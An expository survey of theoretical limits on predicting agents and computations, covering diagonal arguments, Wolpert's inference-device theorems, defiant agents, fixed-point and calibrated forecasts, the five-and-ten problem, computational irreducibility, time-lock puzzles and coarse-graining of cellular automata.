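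Ordinary programming languages have a fixed set of basic operations, so a programmer can't merge 128 of them into a single step. In 1993, Neil Jones showed that constant factors matter in some simple programming languages. Blass and Gurevich state this precisely in *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs*: there is a constant c such that, for every positive d, some problem can be solved in c × d × n steps but not in d × n steps, where n is the length of the input. They prove similar theorems for random access machines, which can access any memory address directly.

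Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) proved that programs in Jones's language can solve more problems when given 232 times as much time. That result alone doesn't rule out a predictor that takes 1% of the decider's time, because such a predictor is only 100 times faster. But Ben-Amram later showed that, in models of this kind, any fixed percentage of extra time lets programs solve more problems if the time limit grows like a polynomial and faster than the input length. Some deciders in these languages therefore have no predictor that takes 1% of their time and is right on every question, even if it only has to work for that one decider.

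The time hierarchy theorem gives similar examples for Turing machines, though only for savings greater than any constant factor. Both proofs use a decider that simulates other programs and reverses their answers. An agent that thinks nothing like this decider may still have a perfect 1% predictor. The theorems don't show how hard that predictor would be to find, or whether an imperfect one could be right on most of the questions the agent actually meets.

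### Does predicting T steps take T + 1?

Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, claims more precisely that if a machine D correctly decides whether an arbitrary machine A halts within T steps, then D needs at least T + 1 steps. The proof assumes that the only way to find A's configuration after T steps is to go through all T steps, since nothing about an arbitrary machine's structure could help. D then needs one more step to give its verdict.

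That assumption fails for any particular A. D could use a larger alphabet and simulate two of A's steps in one of its own. For one fixed machine, input and time limit, D doesn't need to simulate anything, because the answer is a single yes or no and some machine prints the right one.

If one D has to work for every A, the bound is correct, but the diagonal argument gives a better proof. In Sung's setting, D receives the description of A and decides whether A halts within T steps when given that same description. If D always finished within T steps, we could build a machine X that follows D's rules but runs forever whenever D would answer "halts" and stops whenever D would answer "doesn't halt". Given its own description, X would either run forever after D's rules lead to "halts" or stop within T steps after they lead to "doesn't halt". D would be wrong about X in both cases, so a correct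 D must sometimes take at least T + 1 steps.

This proof doesn't assume that D simulates anything. X needs no extra steps for copying because D takes only one description as input. For Turing machines, T + 1 is far too low. By the speed-up argument above, a general D must sometimes take more steps than any fixed multiple of T, again if T grows faster than the input.

Sung also applies the bound to a single machine predicting itself, and concludes that a machine limited to T steps can't decide whether it halts within T steps. But a limit on predicting arbitrary machines doesn't apply to every individual machine. For example, a machine that prints "I halt within a million steps" and then stops correctly predicts its own halting, and finishes well within the limit.

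### Can an agent compute how far ahead it can predict?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent can't in general compute its own prediction horizon, which is how far ahead it can predict accurately. The argument is about chaotic environments, where small errors grow exponentially. If an agent's measurements have an error of ε and it can tolerate an error of δ, Ganguly gives the horizon as

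T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ / (Cε))

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1, errors double at every step, and the agent can tolerate an error of 1. If it starts with an error of 0.001, its predictions fail after about 10 steps. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds only about 10 more steps.

Ganguly claims, with a proof sketch, that no consistent reasoning system can compute the horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. To find the horizon, the agent would have to check whether its predictor stays within the tolerance at every future time and from every possible starting state. Ganguly compares this to the halting problem, and adds that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency and so may be unable to verify its own predictions.

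The sketch leaves out the step connecting the horizon to the halting problem. A full proof could, for instance, turn any program into a chaotic environment whose horizon shows whether the program halts. The formula also weakens the comparison. Ganguly derives it from a lower bound on how fast errors grow, so predictions can't stay accurate beyond T(ε), and the agent doesn't need to check later times. An agent that knows λ and C can calculate this upper limit directly.

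An agent may not know these constants for an unfamiliar environment, and plausibly no single method finds the horizon for every environment. Like Lloyd's result, this would limit general methods, but an agent could still estimate the horizon in its own environment. It would also mostly limit predictions about the world. Ganguly connects it to self-prediction by supposing that the agent's model of the environment includes its own reasoning, but doesn't show that this reasoning is chaotic. Ganguly also suggests that errors in a language model's long chains of reasoning might build up in the same way, but describes this as an illustration without empirical support.

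## When the agent learns the forecast and can act against it

A forecast can fail because the agent learns it before acting. Suppose the agent in the running example reads the forecast of its yes-or-no answer and then always gives the opposite answer. Every forecast it reads will be wrong, even if the forecaster has unlimited time, because the forecaster must still predict either yes or no.

The deciders in the diagonal arguments also contradicted their predictors, but they needed enough time to run those predictors themselves. An agent that is given the forecast can reverse it in a step or two, so feedback is a separate obstacle from the computation that prediction requires.

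### Agents that defy predictions

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine can't predict all of its own future, even if it obeys deterministic laws. Izolda Takács, who traces the later debate to his paper, notes that he derived this from Kurt Gödel's work on statements that a formal system can't prove. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish, much as Popper did, between predictors inside and outside a deterministic universe. An outside observer might be able to predict everything in it, even if no predictor inside it can.

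Donald MacKay, who studied the brain as an information system, made an argument in 1960 that also applies to agents who aren't trying to defy a forecast. Suppose a scientist examines your brain and calculates that you will choose tea over coffee. If you came to believe this, your brain would no longer be in the state the calculation started from, so the forecast might no longer follow. The scientist could look for a forecast that would be correct if you believed it, but MacKay replied that you still wouldn't be mistaken to reject it, since your rejection could make it false. He concluded that you are not unconditionally obliged to believe any forecast of your choice before you make it. This conclusion is only about what you ought to believe, and a scientist who doesn't tell you the forecast can still be right every time.

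Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a forecast can fail even if the predictor keeps it secret. He called an agent contrapredictive if it wants to prove the predictor wrong and values doing something unpredicted more than the difference between its best and worst options. Suppose a diner values soup at 10 and salad at 7. If surprising the predictor is worth 4 to him, he defies either forecast. When he is told "soup", he orders salad, because salad plus the surprise is worth 11 and soup is worth 10. If the surprise is worth only 2, salad comes to 9, so he orders the soup, and the forecast is correct even though he knows it.

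A contrapredictive agent may be able to work out a secret forecast. Scriven assumes that the agent knows all the information the predictor uses and has time to calculate what follows from it before choosing. If this information implied that the diner would order soup, he would work this out and order salad. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast. Reversing the forecast at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the agent repeats that step too and acts against the final forecast.

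Scriven's argument applies only to specific forecasts. If the menu has ten dishes and a predictor names one, a bystander can safely forecast that the diner won't order that dish, though that leaves nine he might order. The diner could also defy a bystander who named a specific dish, but an agent with n options can defy at most n − 1 different forecasts. For example, if two forecasters disagree about whether an agent will answer yes or no, the agent can't prove both wrong.

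### Do both sides have enough time?

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in this argument. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including any calculation the agent does to copy the forecast, and the agent has to copy the predictor's calculation. The time each needs therefore depends on how much the other uses.

Suppose that to finish its forecast, the predictor needs 100 more steps than the diner has, and that to copy the predictor's calculation, the diner needs 100 more steps than the predictor has. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. If the diner has 1,000 steps and the predictor has 1,100, the predictor finishes, the diner can't discover the forecast, and the forecast is correct. If the diner has 1,200 steps instead, the predictor would need 1,300, so it doesn't finish and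 has to guess.

The Compatibility Premise is Lewis and Richardson's name for the assumption that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. They reject it because they see no reason to accept it, and they take the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as evidence against it. They don't prove that it is false. Even without the premise, they accept that for every predictor, some agent can defy it. This resembles the result of the diagonal argument for deciders with a deadline. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that some agent can defy every predictor.

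An agent that could postpone its choice until it had copied any calculation, however long, would defy every predictor. But if the agent can have unlimited time, so can the predictor, and Lewis and Richardson show that neither would then ever stop calculating unless the Compatibility Premise were true after all. They don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

Their reply works for a predictor that competes with a separate agent, but an agent that forecasts itself doesn't have to copy anything. If it spends 10,000 steps on a forecast and leaves the result where its deliberation can read it, it can use its whole million-step deliberation to react. A program of a few lines can read a forecast and do the opposite, so defying a forecast doesn't require anything outside physics. *Uncomputability and free will* uses a similar agent in its diagonal argument, but its suggestion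 that the part of an agent responsible for free choice must be outside physics doesn't follow.

### A question that a device can't answer correctly

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) proves a related limit that doesn't depend on time or motives. His theorem concerns inference devices, which include anything that predicts, observes, remembers or controls part of the world.

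Let u stand for a complete history of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions of u:

- The setup X(u) describes how the device is prepared, including the question it is asked.
- The conclusion Y(u) is the device's answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one possible history.

The device infers a quantity Γ(u) if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ(u) = γ?" This means that in every history with X(u) = x, the device answers yes if and only if Γ(u) = γ. To infer whether it will rain tomorrow, for example, the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it rain?" and another for "Will it stay dry?"

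Wolpert's first demon theorem states that every device fails to infer some quantity. The name refers to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that could calculate the entire future from a complete knowledge of the present. The proof is short:

1. Let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y.
2. One possible value of Y is −1. To infer Y, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Y equal to −1?"
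3. In every history with that setup, the device would answer yes if and only if its answer was no. This is impossible, so the device doesn't infer Y.

Nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer this question with no?" Faster computers or different laws of physics would not change this. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) adds that a device asked such a question fails even if it answers after the event, or if someone programs the correct answer into it beforehand.

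The theorem guarantees only one such question for each device, and it is a very contrived one. Wolpert also shows that, for any quantity, some device can infer it, so a second device might predict the first one's answer. But two devices can't always predict each other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Alice answers yes, Bob must also answer yes to be right, which makes Alice wrong. If she answers no, Bob must answer no, and she is wrong again. This second demon theorem requires that setting up one device never restricts how the other can be set up, so that we can ask both questions in the same history.

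*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proposes a laboratory experiment based on this idea. As in the diagonal argument, a control program runs a deterministic predictor on the program's own description, then makes the experiment record the opposite of the predicted result. In the optical version, a single photon can reach either of two detectors, and the controller sends it to the one the predictor did not forecast. The paper does not report that anyone has built this version, and it notes that the contradiction comes from self-reference, not quantum mechanics.

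They also suggest a safeguard, which they call a Gödel-safe architecture. The system must not pass its description through the predictor to any control that can affect the result of the same run. It may still log the description or use it to prepare later runs. The drawback is that the system can no longer use a prediction about the current run to adjust that run.

### The sealed envelope

The same precaution works for people. Aaronson points out that if Alice can predict Bob, she can prove it without telling him the prediction beforehand. She can put it in a sealed envelope and let him open it after he has acted. She can also send him a cryptographic commitment, a coded message he can't read until she gives him the key. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, it would probably change Bob's view of himself as radically as knowing the predictions in advance would.

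An agent can do something similar by storing its forecast where its deliberation can't read it. The forecast is then no harder to get right than a forecast of any other machine with the same program. However, the agent can't use the forecast to make the decision, and using it for other purposes can still reveal it to the deliberation. Scriven describes an insurer who turns down a driver with a bad accident record. The insurer never announces a forecast, but the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident and may drive more carefully as a result. An agent that reserves memory for the work that would follow a "yes" could reveal its forecast in the same way if its deliberation has access to the amount of memory left.

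### Forecasts that stay correct

A forecaster that can't hide its forecast can try to allow for the agent's reaction. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that this is impossible, pointing out that adaptive control, a branch of engineering, already deals with such effects. The forecaster has to find a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after the agent learns it and reacts.

Suppose the forecaster tells an agent "you will choose A with probability p", and the agent chooses A with probability r(p). The forecast is correct if r(p) = p. If r is the same for every p, the agent ignores the forecast, so telling the agent the forecast causes no problem. For example, an agent checking whether a number is even has no reason to change its answer because of a forecast.

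A defiant agent might choose A whenever p is below 0.5 and choose B otherwise. Then r(p) is 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. For example, the agent is certain to choose A if the forecast is 0.49 and certain to choose B if it is 0.5.

An agent with a milder reaction might have r(p) = 0.9 − 0.2p. The more strongly the forecaster expects A, the less likely the agent is to choose it. Setting r(p) equal to p gives 1.2p = 0.9, so the correct forecast is p = 0.75. The forecaster can also find this value by repeated correction. If it starts with 0.9, it finds that the agent would choose A with probability 0.72. Revising the forecast to 0.72 changes the probability to 0.756, and the next revision changes it to 0.7488. Each round reduces the error to a fifth of its previous size, so in this case the endless series of corrections converges on the right forecast.

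Scriven thought that a defiant agent could falsify statistical forecasts just as easily as specific ones. If the predictor expects a certain kind of choice a fraction p of the time, the agent can make that choice a fraction r(p) = 1 − p of the time. This falsifies every forecast except 0.5. Solving p = 1 − p finds that forecast, but repeatedly correcting a wrong forecast doesn't, because 0.9 is corrected to 0.1 and then back to 0.9.

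### When a fixed point exists

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a correct forecast exists whenever the agent's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast causes only a small change in the agent's probabilities. The theorem guarantees that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set in a finite number of dimensions to itself has a fixed point, which is a point the function leaves unchanged. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Probability forecasts over a finite number of options form such a set, and a fixed point of the agent's reaction is a correct forecast. Herbert Simon used the theorem in 1954 to argue that a published election forecast can be correct even though voters react to it.

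With two options, the difference r(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0, because r can't be below 0, and zero or negative at p = 1, because r can't be above 1. If r is continuous, the difference must be zero at some p from 0 to 1.

The agent with a threshold at 0.5 has no fixed point because r jumps there. If it tossed a fair coin when told exactly 0.5, that forecast would be correct despite the jump, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a fixed point to exist. Reflective oracles, which are idealised machines that answer questions about programs that consult them, also randomise in borderline cases. Logical induction handles sentences that refer to their own probability in a related way.

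A correct forecast may exist but be hard to find. Suppose r falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as p goes from 0.49 to 0.51. The forecast 0.5 is correct, but if the forecaster says 0.49, the agent chooses A every time. A forecast one percentage point away from the correct one is then 51 points away from the agent's actual probability of choosing A. Finding the fixed point can also take a lot of computation, because the forecaster has to know how the agent would react to forecasts the agent never hears. If the only way to find r(p) for one value of p is to run the agent, each value takes a full deliberation, so the forecast can't be made with 1% of the deliberation's computation.

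Some agents have several fixed points. For an agent that tends to follow forecasts, r(p) might be 3p² − 2p³, so forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all be correct. The forecaster can then make the agent choose A by forecasting A, or B by forecasting B, and be right either way. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful predictor could control an agent by choosing among the forecasts that would come true. They add that the agent determines how it responds to forecasts, so it can set up its responses to its own advantage.

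### Calibration

A probability forecast of a single choice is hard to check, so forecasters are often judged by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the agent chooses A on 70% of the occasions when the forecast for A is 70%, and the same holds for every other probability.

A forecast can be calibrated without being informative. If an agent answers yes to half of all questions, always forecasting 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which questions will get a yes. The fixed point of 0.75 has the same weakness. Predicting A every time would be right in 75% of cases, which is no better than the baseline.

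Even calibration can be impossible against an agent that reacts to the forecast. Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, the threshold agent chooses A exactly when the forecast for A is below 50%, so A always happens after a forecast below 50% and never after a higher one or one of exactly 50%. Over a long series, the forecasts in at least one of these two groups must be far from how often A happens in that group.

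In 1998, Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising. Their method becomes calibrated in the long run, with probability approaching 1, for any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if the agent knows the method and all past forecasts, provided its choice doesn't depend on the latest random draw. A simple version records how often A followed each forecast. If A has happened too often after forecasts of 49% and too rarely after forecasts of 51%, the method picks one of those two forecasts at random, with probabilities set so that, whatever the agent does, the expected errors roughly cancel out.

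If the agent sees whether the forecast is 49% or 51% before it acts, it can defy either one. Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore has to keep its forecast hidden, in something like Aaronson's envelope, at least until the agent has chosen.

### Does a good score require a correct forecast?

One could train a forecaster to find fixed points by rewarding it for accuracy. The usual rewards are proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. That result assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and co-authors showed in 2022 and 2023 that when it does, the best-scoring forecast may not be a fixed point.

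The agent with r(p) = 0.9 − 0.2p is an example. Let the penalty be (1 − p)² if the agent chooses A and p² if it doesn't, which is a proper scoring rule. The expected penalty is

r(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − r(p))p² = 0.9 − 2p + 1.4p²

The expected penalty is 0.1875 at the fixed point of 0.75, but it is lowest, at about 0.1857, when the forecaster announces p ≈ 0.714. The agent then chooses A with a probability of about 0.757, so the forecaster scores slightly better by announcing a number it knows is too low. The low forecast makes the agent's choice a little less uncertain, which reduces the penalty by more than the inaccuracy adds.

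This error is small, but Oesterheld and his co-authors often found errors of more than 5 to 10% in simulations. They also proved that if there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. This isn't possible in general with three or more outcomes. An alternative is to make the forecaster treat the agent's probabilities as given when choosing its forecast, so that it gains nothing by influencing them. Then only fixed points are stable.

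For the agent that tends to follow forecasts, forecasts of 0 and 1 both earn a perfect score, while 0.5 is equally correct but has an expected penalty of 0.25. Rewarding accuracy therefore encourages the forecaster to push the agent towards choosing one option with certainty, even if the other option is better for the agent.

### Can an agent predict a choice while making it?

Some philosophers think that an agent can't have probabilities for its own options while it is choosing between them. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a decision theory should contain no such probabilities, and Isaac Levi later argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument is about betting. Suppose Ana thinks she is 80% likely to accept a job. If this is a real probability, she should be willing to pay up to £80 for a bet that pays £100 if she accepts. But once she has the bet, accepting the job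 is worth £100 more to her, which may be enough to make her accept. So the price she would pay doesn't measure how likely she was to accept before anyone offered the bet.

Levi also argued that an agent can deliberate about an option only if it regards that option as open. If Ana is already certain that she will accept the job, she can't deliberate about whether to accept it.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek disagree. They think the betting argument shows that bets measure these probabilities poorly, not that Ana has none. A thermometer that heats the water it measures gives a wrong reading, but the water still had a temperature. Ana can also have a probability for what she will do next year, and it would be odd if it disappeared as soon as she began to think about the choice.

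Joyce and Hájek have the stronger argument about betting. Levi's point about certainty is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't rule out a forecast of 80%, or one made before the agent starts to deliberate. Both sides can accept that Seth Lloyd, on his way to the restaurant, could have predicted that he would order his usual lunch.

### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty about one's own action also causes a technical problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an easy choice. An agent that cares only about money can take either $5 or $10, so it should take the $10. But if it already knows that it will take the $10, it may have trouble working out what would happen if it took the $5.

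In probability theory, the expected value of an action depends on the probability of each outcome given that action. That probability is the probability that the action and the outcome both occur, divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $5, both probabilities in the division are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

An agent that uses logical proofs can go wrong in a more surprising way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and its environment's program. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

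The explanation uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here P is the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
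3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent makes no logical error, and P is true. But under P, the $10 is worthless only because the agent doesn't take it, so P is useless for comparing the options. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct the problem, since the longer search lets the agent find the proof.

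The outcome depends partly on the agent's design. An agent that accepts any proof about the value of both options, and looks for short proofs first, takes the $10 here because the correct proof is very short. But in an environment that is harder to predict, a spurious proof may be the shortest. A little uncertainty about its own action doesn't reliably help the agent either. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can assign a value to turning right, but that value includes the bad effects of damaged circuits, and this alone may keep it turning left.

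One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each option, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what happens when it does. Demski and Garrabrant suggest doing this by having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. This rule deliberately makes the agent act against its forecast, the same behavior that makes forecasts fail, so the agent can never be certain of its own action.

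The remedy works less well when others can predict the agent too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. The applicant could then conclude that stealing pays, but if he made a habit of it, the interviewer would notice and not hire him.

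## Computations whose results can be found without running them in full

The diagonal argument rules out a fast forecasting method that works for every program, but not shortcuts for particular computations. Stephen Wolfram calls a computation "computationally irreducible" if it has no shortcut. Finding its state after a million steps requires running those steps or doing another calculation that takes about as long.

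### Rules with and without shortcuts

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of black and white cells that all update at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the next colour for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

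The colour of one cell after 1,000 steps depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on back to 2,001 cells in the starting row. Working forward from those 2,001 cells to find the colour takes exactly 1,000,000 single-cell updates.

Under Rule 150, a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. Over two steps, each neighbour's influence arrives twice and cancels out, so a cell's colour depends in the same way on itself and the cells two places to its left and right. Each time the number of steps doubles, so does this distance. Finding a cell's colour after 1,024 steps therefore takes three lookups in the starting row instead of more than a million updates. The cell is black if an odd number of cells among itself and those 1,024 places to its left and right were black at the start.

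Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30, which produces patterns that look random. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most rules with random-looking or otherwise complex behaviour are irreducible. He also suspected that the brain's overall behaviour is irreducible and that this is why human will appears free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. That objection doesn't affect the claim that the brain's behaviour is irreducible, but Wolfram offered no proof of that claim.

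### A formal definition

"About as long" is vague. Wolfram accepted that irreducible systems can have some "superficial" shortcuts, but he didn't define the term precisely. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proposes a formal definition of irreducibility. Let f(n) be the nth state of a system, such as the nth row of a cellular automaton. Roughly, f is irreducible if every efficient machine that computes f(n) must also compute f(1), f(2) and every other earlier value, or something close to them.

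*Explaining Emergence* (2023) defines "close". The machine must write down an intermediate result for each earlier value, and a fixed second machine must be able to convert each result into the true value quickly. If computing all the values up to f(1,000) takes a million steps, each conversion may take around 1,000 steps, the average number per value. Without a time limit, the second machine could compute each value from scratch, so anything the first machine wrote would count as an intermediate result.

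Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no computation of an irreducible system's nth state can be faster than simulating the system. Showing that a given system is irreducible is much harder. *Explaining Emergence* lists two famous candidates as unproved: rule 110, which can carry out any computation, and Langton's ant, a simple machine that moves around a grid. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents the problem.

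### Must a prediction contain a copy of what it predicts?

Krumm and Müller conjecture that universal machines can reproduce most other machines' outputs only by simulating them step by step, a property they call "computational sourcehood." Unlike irreducibility, which means only that a prediction can't be much faster than the original process, sourcehood means that even a very slow prediction must contain a copy of that process.

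Krumm and Müller tried several ways to make precise the conjecture that finding a machine's output requires simulating it step by step. The conjecture can't hold for every machine. For example, a machine might read n symbols, compute the 2^n-th prime number, discard it and output nothing. A universal machine could include a check that recognises this machine and outputs nothing straight away. They therefore claim only that step-by-step simulation is necessary for a large and diverse set of machines.

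They also need a test for whether one machine contains a simulation of another. The test must require more than a simple function that computes the simulated machine's successive states from the simulator's. Under that requirement alone, a clock that only adds one mark to its tape at every step would count as simulating every machine. A function could count the marks, run any chosen machine for that many steps, and output the result. This takes time proportional to the amount of tape in use, so the function counts as simple by the usual standard.

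The same test can also miss real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates every step but encrypts nearly all of the simulated memory, using a key that takes very long to compute. They argue informally that no simple function could read the encrypted memory. They finally propose that similar states of the simulated machine should correspond to similar states of the simulator, but they don't have a definition of "similar", so the conjecture isn't yet precise enough to prove or refute.

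The clock example also shows why the cost ratio should include the computation used to interpret a forecaster's output when that interpretation takes a lot of computation.

### A million squarings

A shortcut can be easy to miss even in a simple calculation. One such calculation starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. For example, 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on.

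Suppose an agent's deliberation consists of 1,000,000 of these squarings. One shortcut is to notice that the fifth result is the same as the first. Each result depends only on the one before, so the first four results repeat forever. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 4, the final result is the fourth number in the cycle, 9. The forecast takes five squarings and a division.

Another shortcut uses the factorization 77 = 7 × 11. After a million squarings, the result is the remainder when 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000 is divided by 77. By a theorem of Euler's, 2^60 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, where 60 is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1). One can therefore subtract any multiple of 60 from the exponent without changing the result. Dividing 2^1,000,000 by 60 leaves 16, which one can find in about 20 squarings because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits. The answer is the remainder when 2^16 is divided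 by 77, which is 9.

The results must repeat within 77 steps when the modulus is 77, but with a well-chosen modulus of 600 digits, the cycle is far too long to find by waiting for a repeat. The shortcut that uses the modulus's factors still works, but only for someone who knows them.

### Time-lock puzzles

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposes a way to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a chosen amount of time has passed. The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product n, along with a number t. To find the solution, a solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, keeping the remainder after division by n each time. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers in parallel doesn't help much (Rivest, 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*).

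Rivest issued a puzzle of this kind in 1999, with a modulus of 2,048 bits and about 80 trillion squarings. The creator, who knows the primes, can reduce the exponent as in the example above and needs only about 2,100 squarings, roughly one for every 40 billion in the full computation.

According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle after three and a half years of computing, 15 years earlier than MIT expected. He performed the squarings rather than finding a shortcut. In a statement quoted by My TechDecisions, Rivest said that the challenge of 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much more than he had predicted.

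Cryptographers believe that a fast solution is impossible without the factors of n, and The Register (2019) reported this as fact, but nobody has proved it. Cryptographers have shown, in a restricted model of computation, that any method of speeding up the squarings could also be used to factor n. This rules out a fast solution only if factoring is hard, which is also unproved, and a large enough quantum computer could factor n quickly.

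A fast program exists for any particular n, because the two primes can be written into it. The calculation is therefore reducible under a definition that considers every possible machine, even if nobody can find the machine that reduces it. Similarly, an agent's deliberation might have a very quick shortcut that the agent has no practical way to discover, while its designer knows the shortcut and can easily predict the agent.

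### Predicting a summary

There may be a shortcut for predicting a summary of a system's state even when none is known for predicting the full state. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N, represented each block by one coarse cell, and looked for a rule that updates the coarse row from the coarse row alone. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising the result must give exactly the same coarse row as summarising the starting row and running the coarse rule for one step.

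One coarse update covers N cells for N steps, so it replaces N² original updates. With blocks of ten cells, the coarse updates would therefore take 1% of the original computation, if each takes no more computation than an original update.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. How useful the summaries are depends on what they leave out.

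Rule 146 produces random-looking patterns. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one coarse cell, which was black only if the whole block was black. This works because three adjacent cells can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, a very simple rule that makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

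A forecaster can therefore tell whether a block of three will be entirely black after 999 steps by checking whether the 2,001 cells around it were all black at the start. The forecast is always right, but for a random starting row, the chance of a "yes" is 1 in 2^2001. Even after only three steps, always answering "no" is right 511 times out of 512, so the shortcut barely improves accuracy.

The summary of rule 110 is even less informative. Rule 110 never produces the five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white, so it can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld represented this pattern by a black coarse cell and every other pattern by a white one, so every coarse cell after the start is white. They describe this as a predictable summary of an irreducible system, "however trivial". They call rule 110 irreducible because it can carry out any computation, which is a looser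 standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer account of the experiments, distinguishes between losing relevant and irrelevant detail. A detail is irrelevant if changing it makes no difference to the system's long-term behaviour. For rule 110 with blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge enough equivalent patterns to eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible ones (28%) without losing anything relevant. But this only shortens the record of a block from 12 bits to about 11.5. The summary of rule 146 saves much more because it discards relevant detail.

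Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, is a more useful example. Each black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. With blocks of two, the coarse cells can show whether a stretch of road is empty, half full or jammed, and they follow their own rule. Someone who only wants to know where the jams will be doesn't have to track individual cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton whose cells each contain a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so the digits are easy to forecast even though the letters may not be. But the letters have no effect on the digits, so if the digits are an agent's answer, the letters aren't part of its deliberation, and ignoring them doesn't count as saving computation.

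Finding a summary can take far more computation than using it. For blocks of N cells, there are 2^(2^N) ways to assign a colour to every pattern, which is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) avoided testing them all by assigning one pattern at a time and backtracking as soon as two requirements conflicted. They searched all block sizes up to seven on a laptop and found 56 new simplifications of one elementary rule to another. Many of these were to rule 0 or rule 255, which turn every cell the same colour, so they are as uninformative as the summary of rule 110.

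The 16 exceptions have no known summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work, but no one knows how to prove that a rule can't be summarised at any block size.

### Halting in the typical case

Another approach is to ask how common unpredictable programs are. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of whole numbers almost decidable if a procedure can settle membership for a recognisable collection of numbers that makes up nearly 100% of all whole numbers. If each number stands for a program, the set of programs that halt can be almost decidable even though no procedure settles every case.

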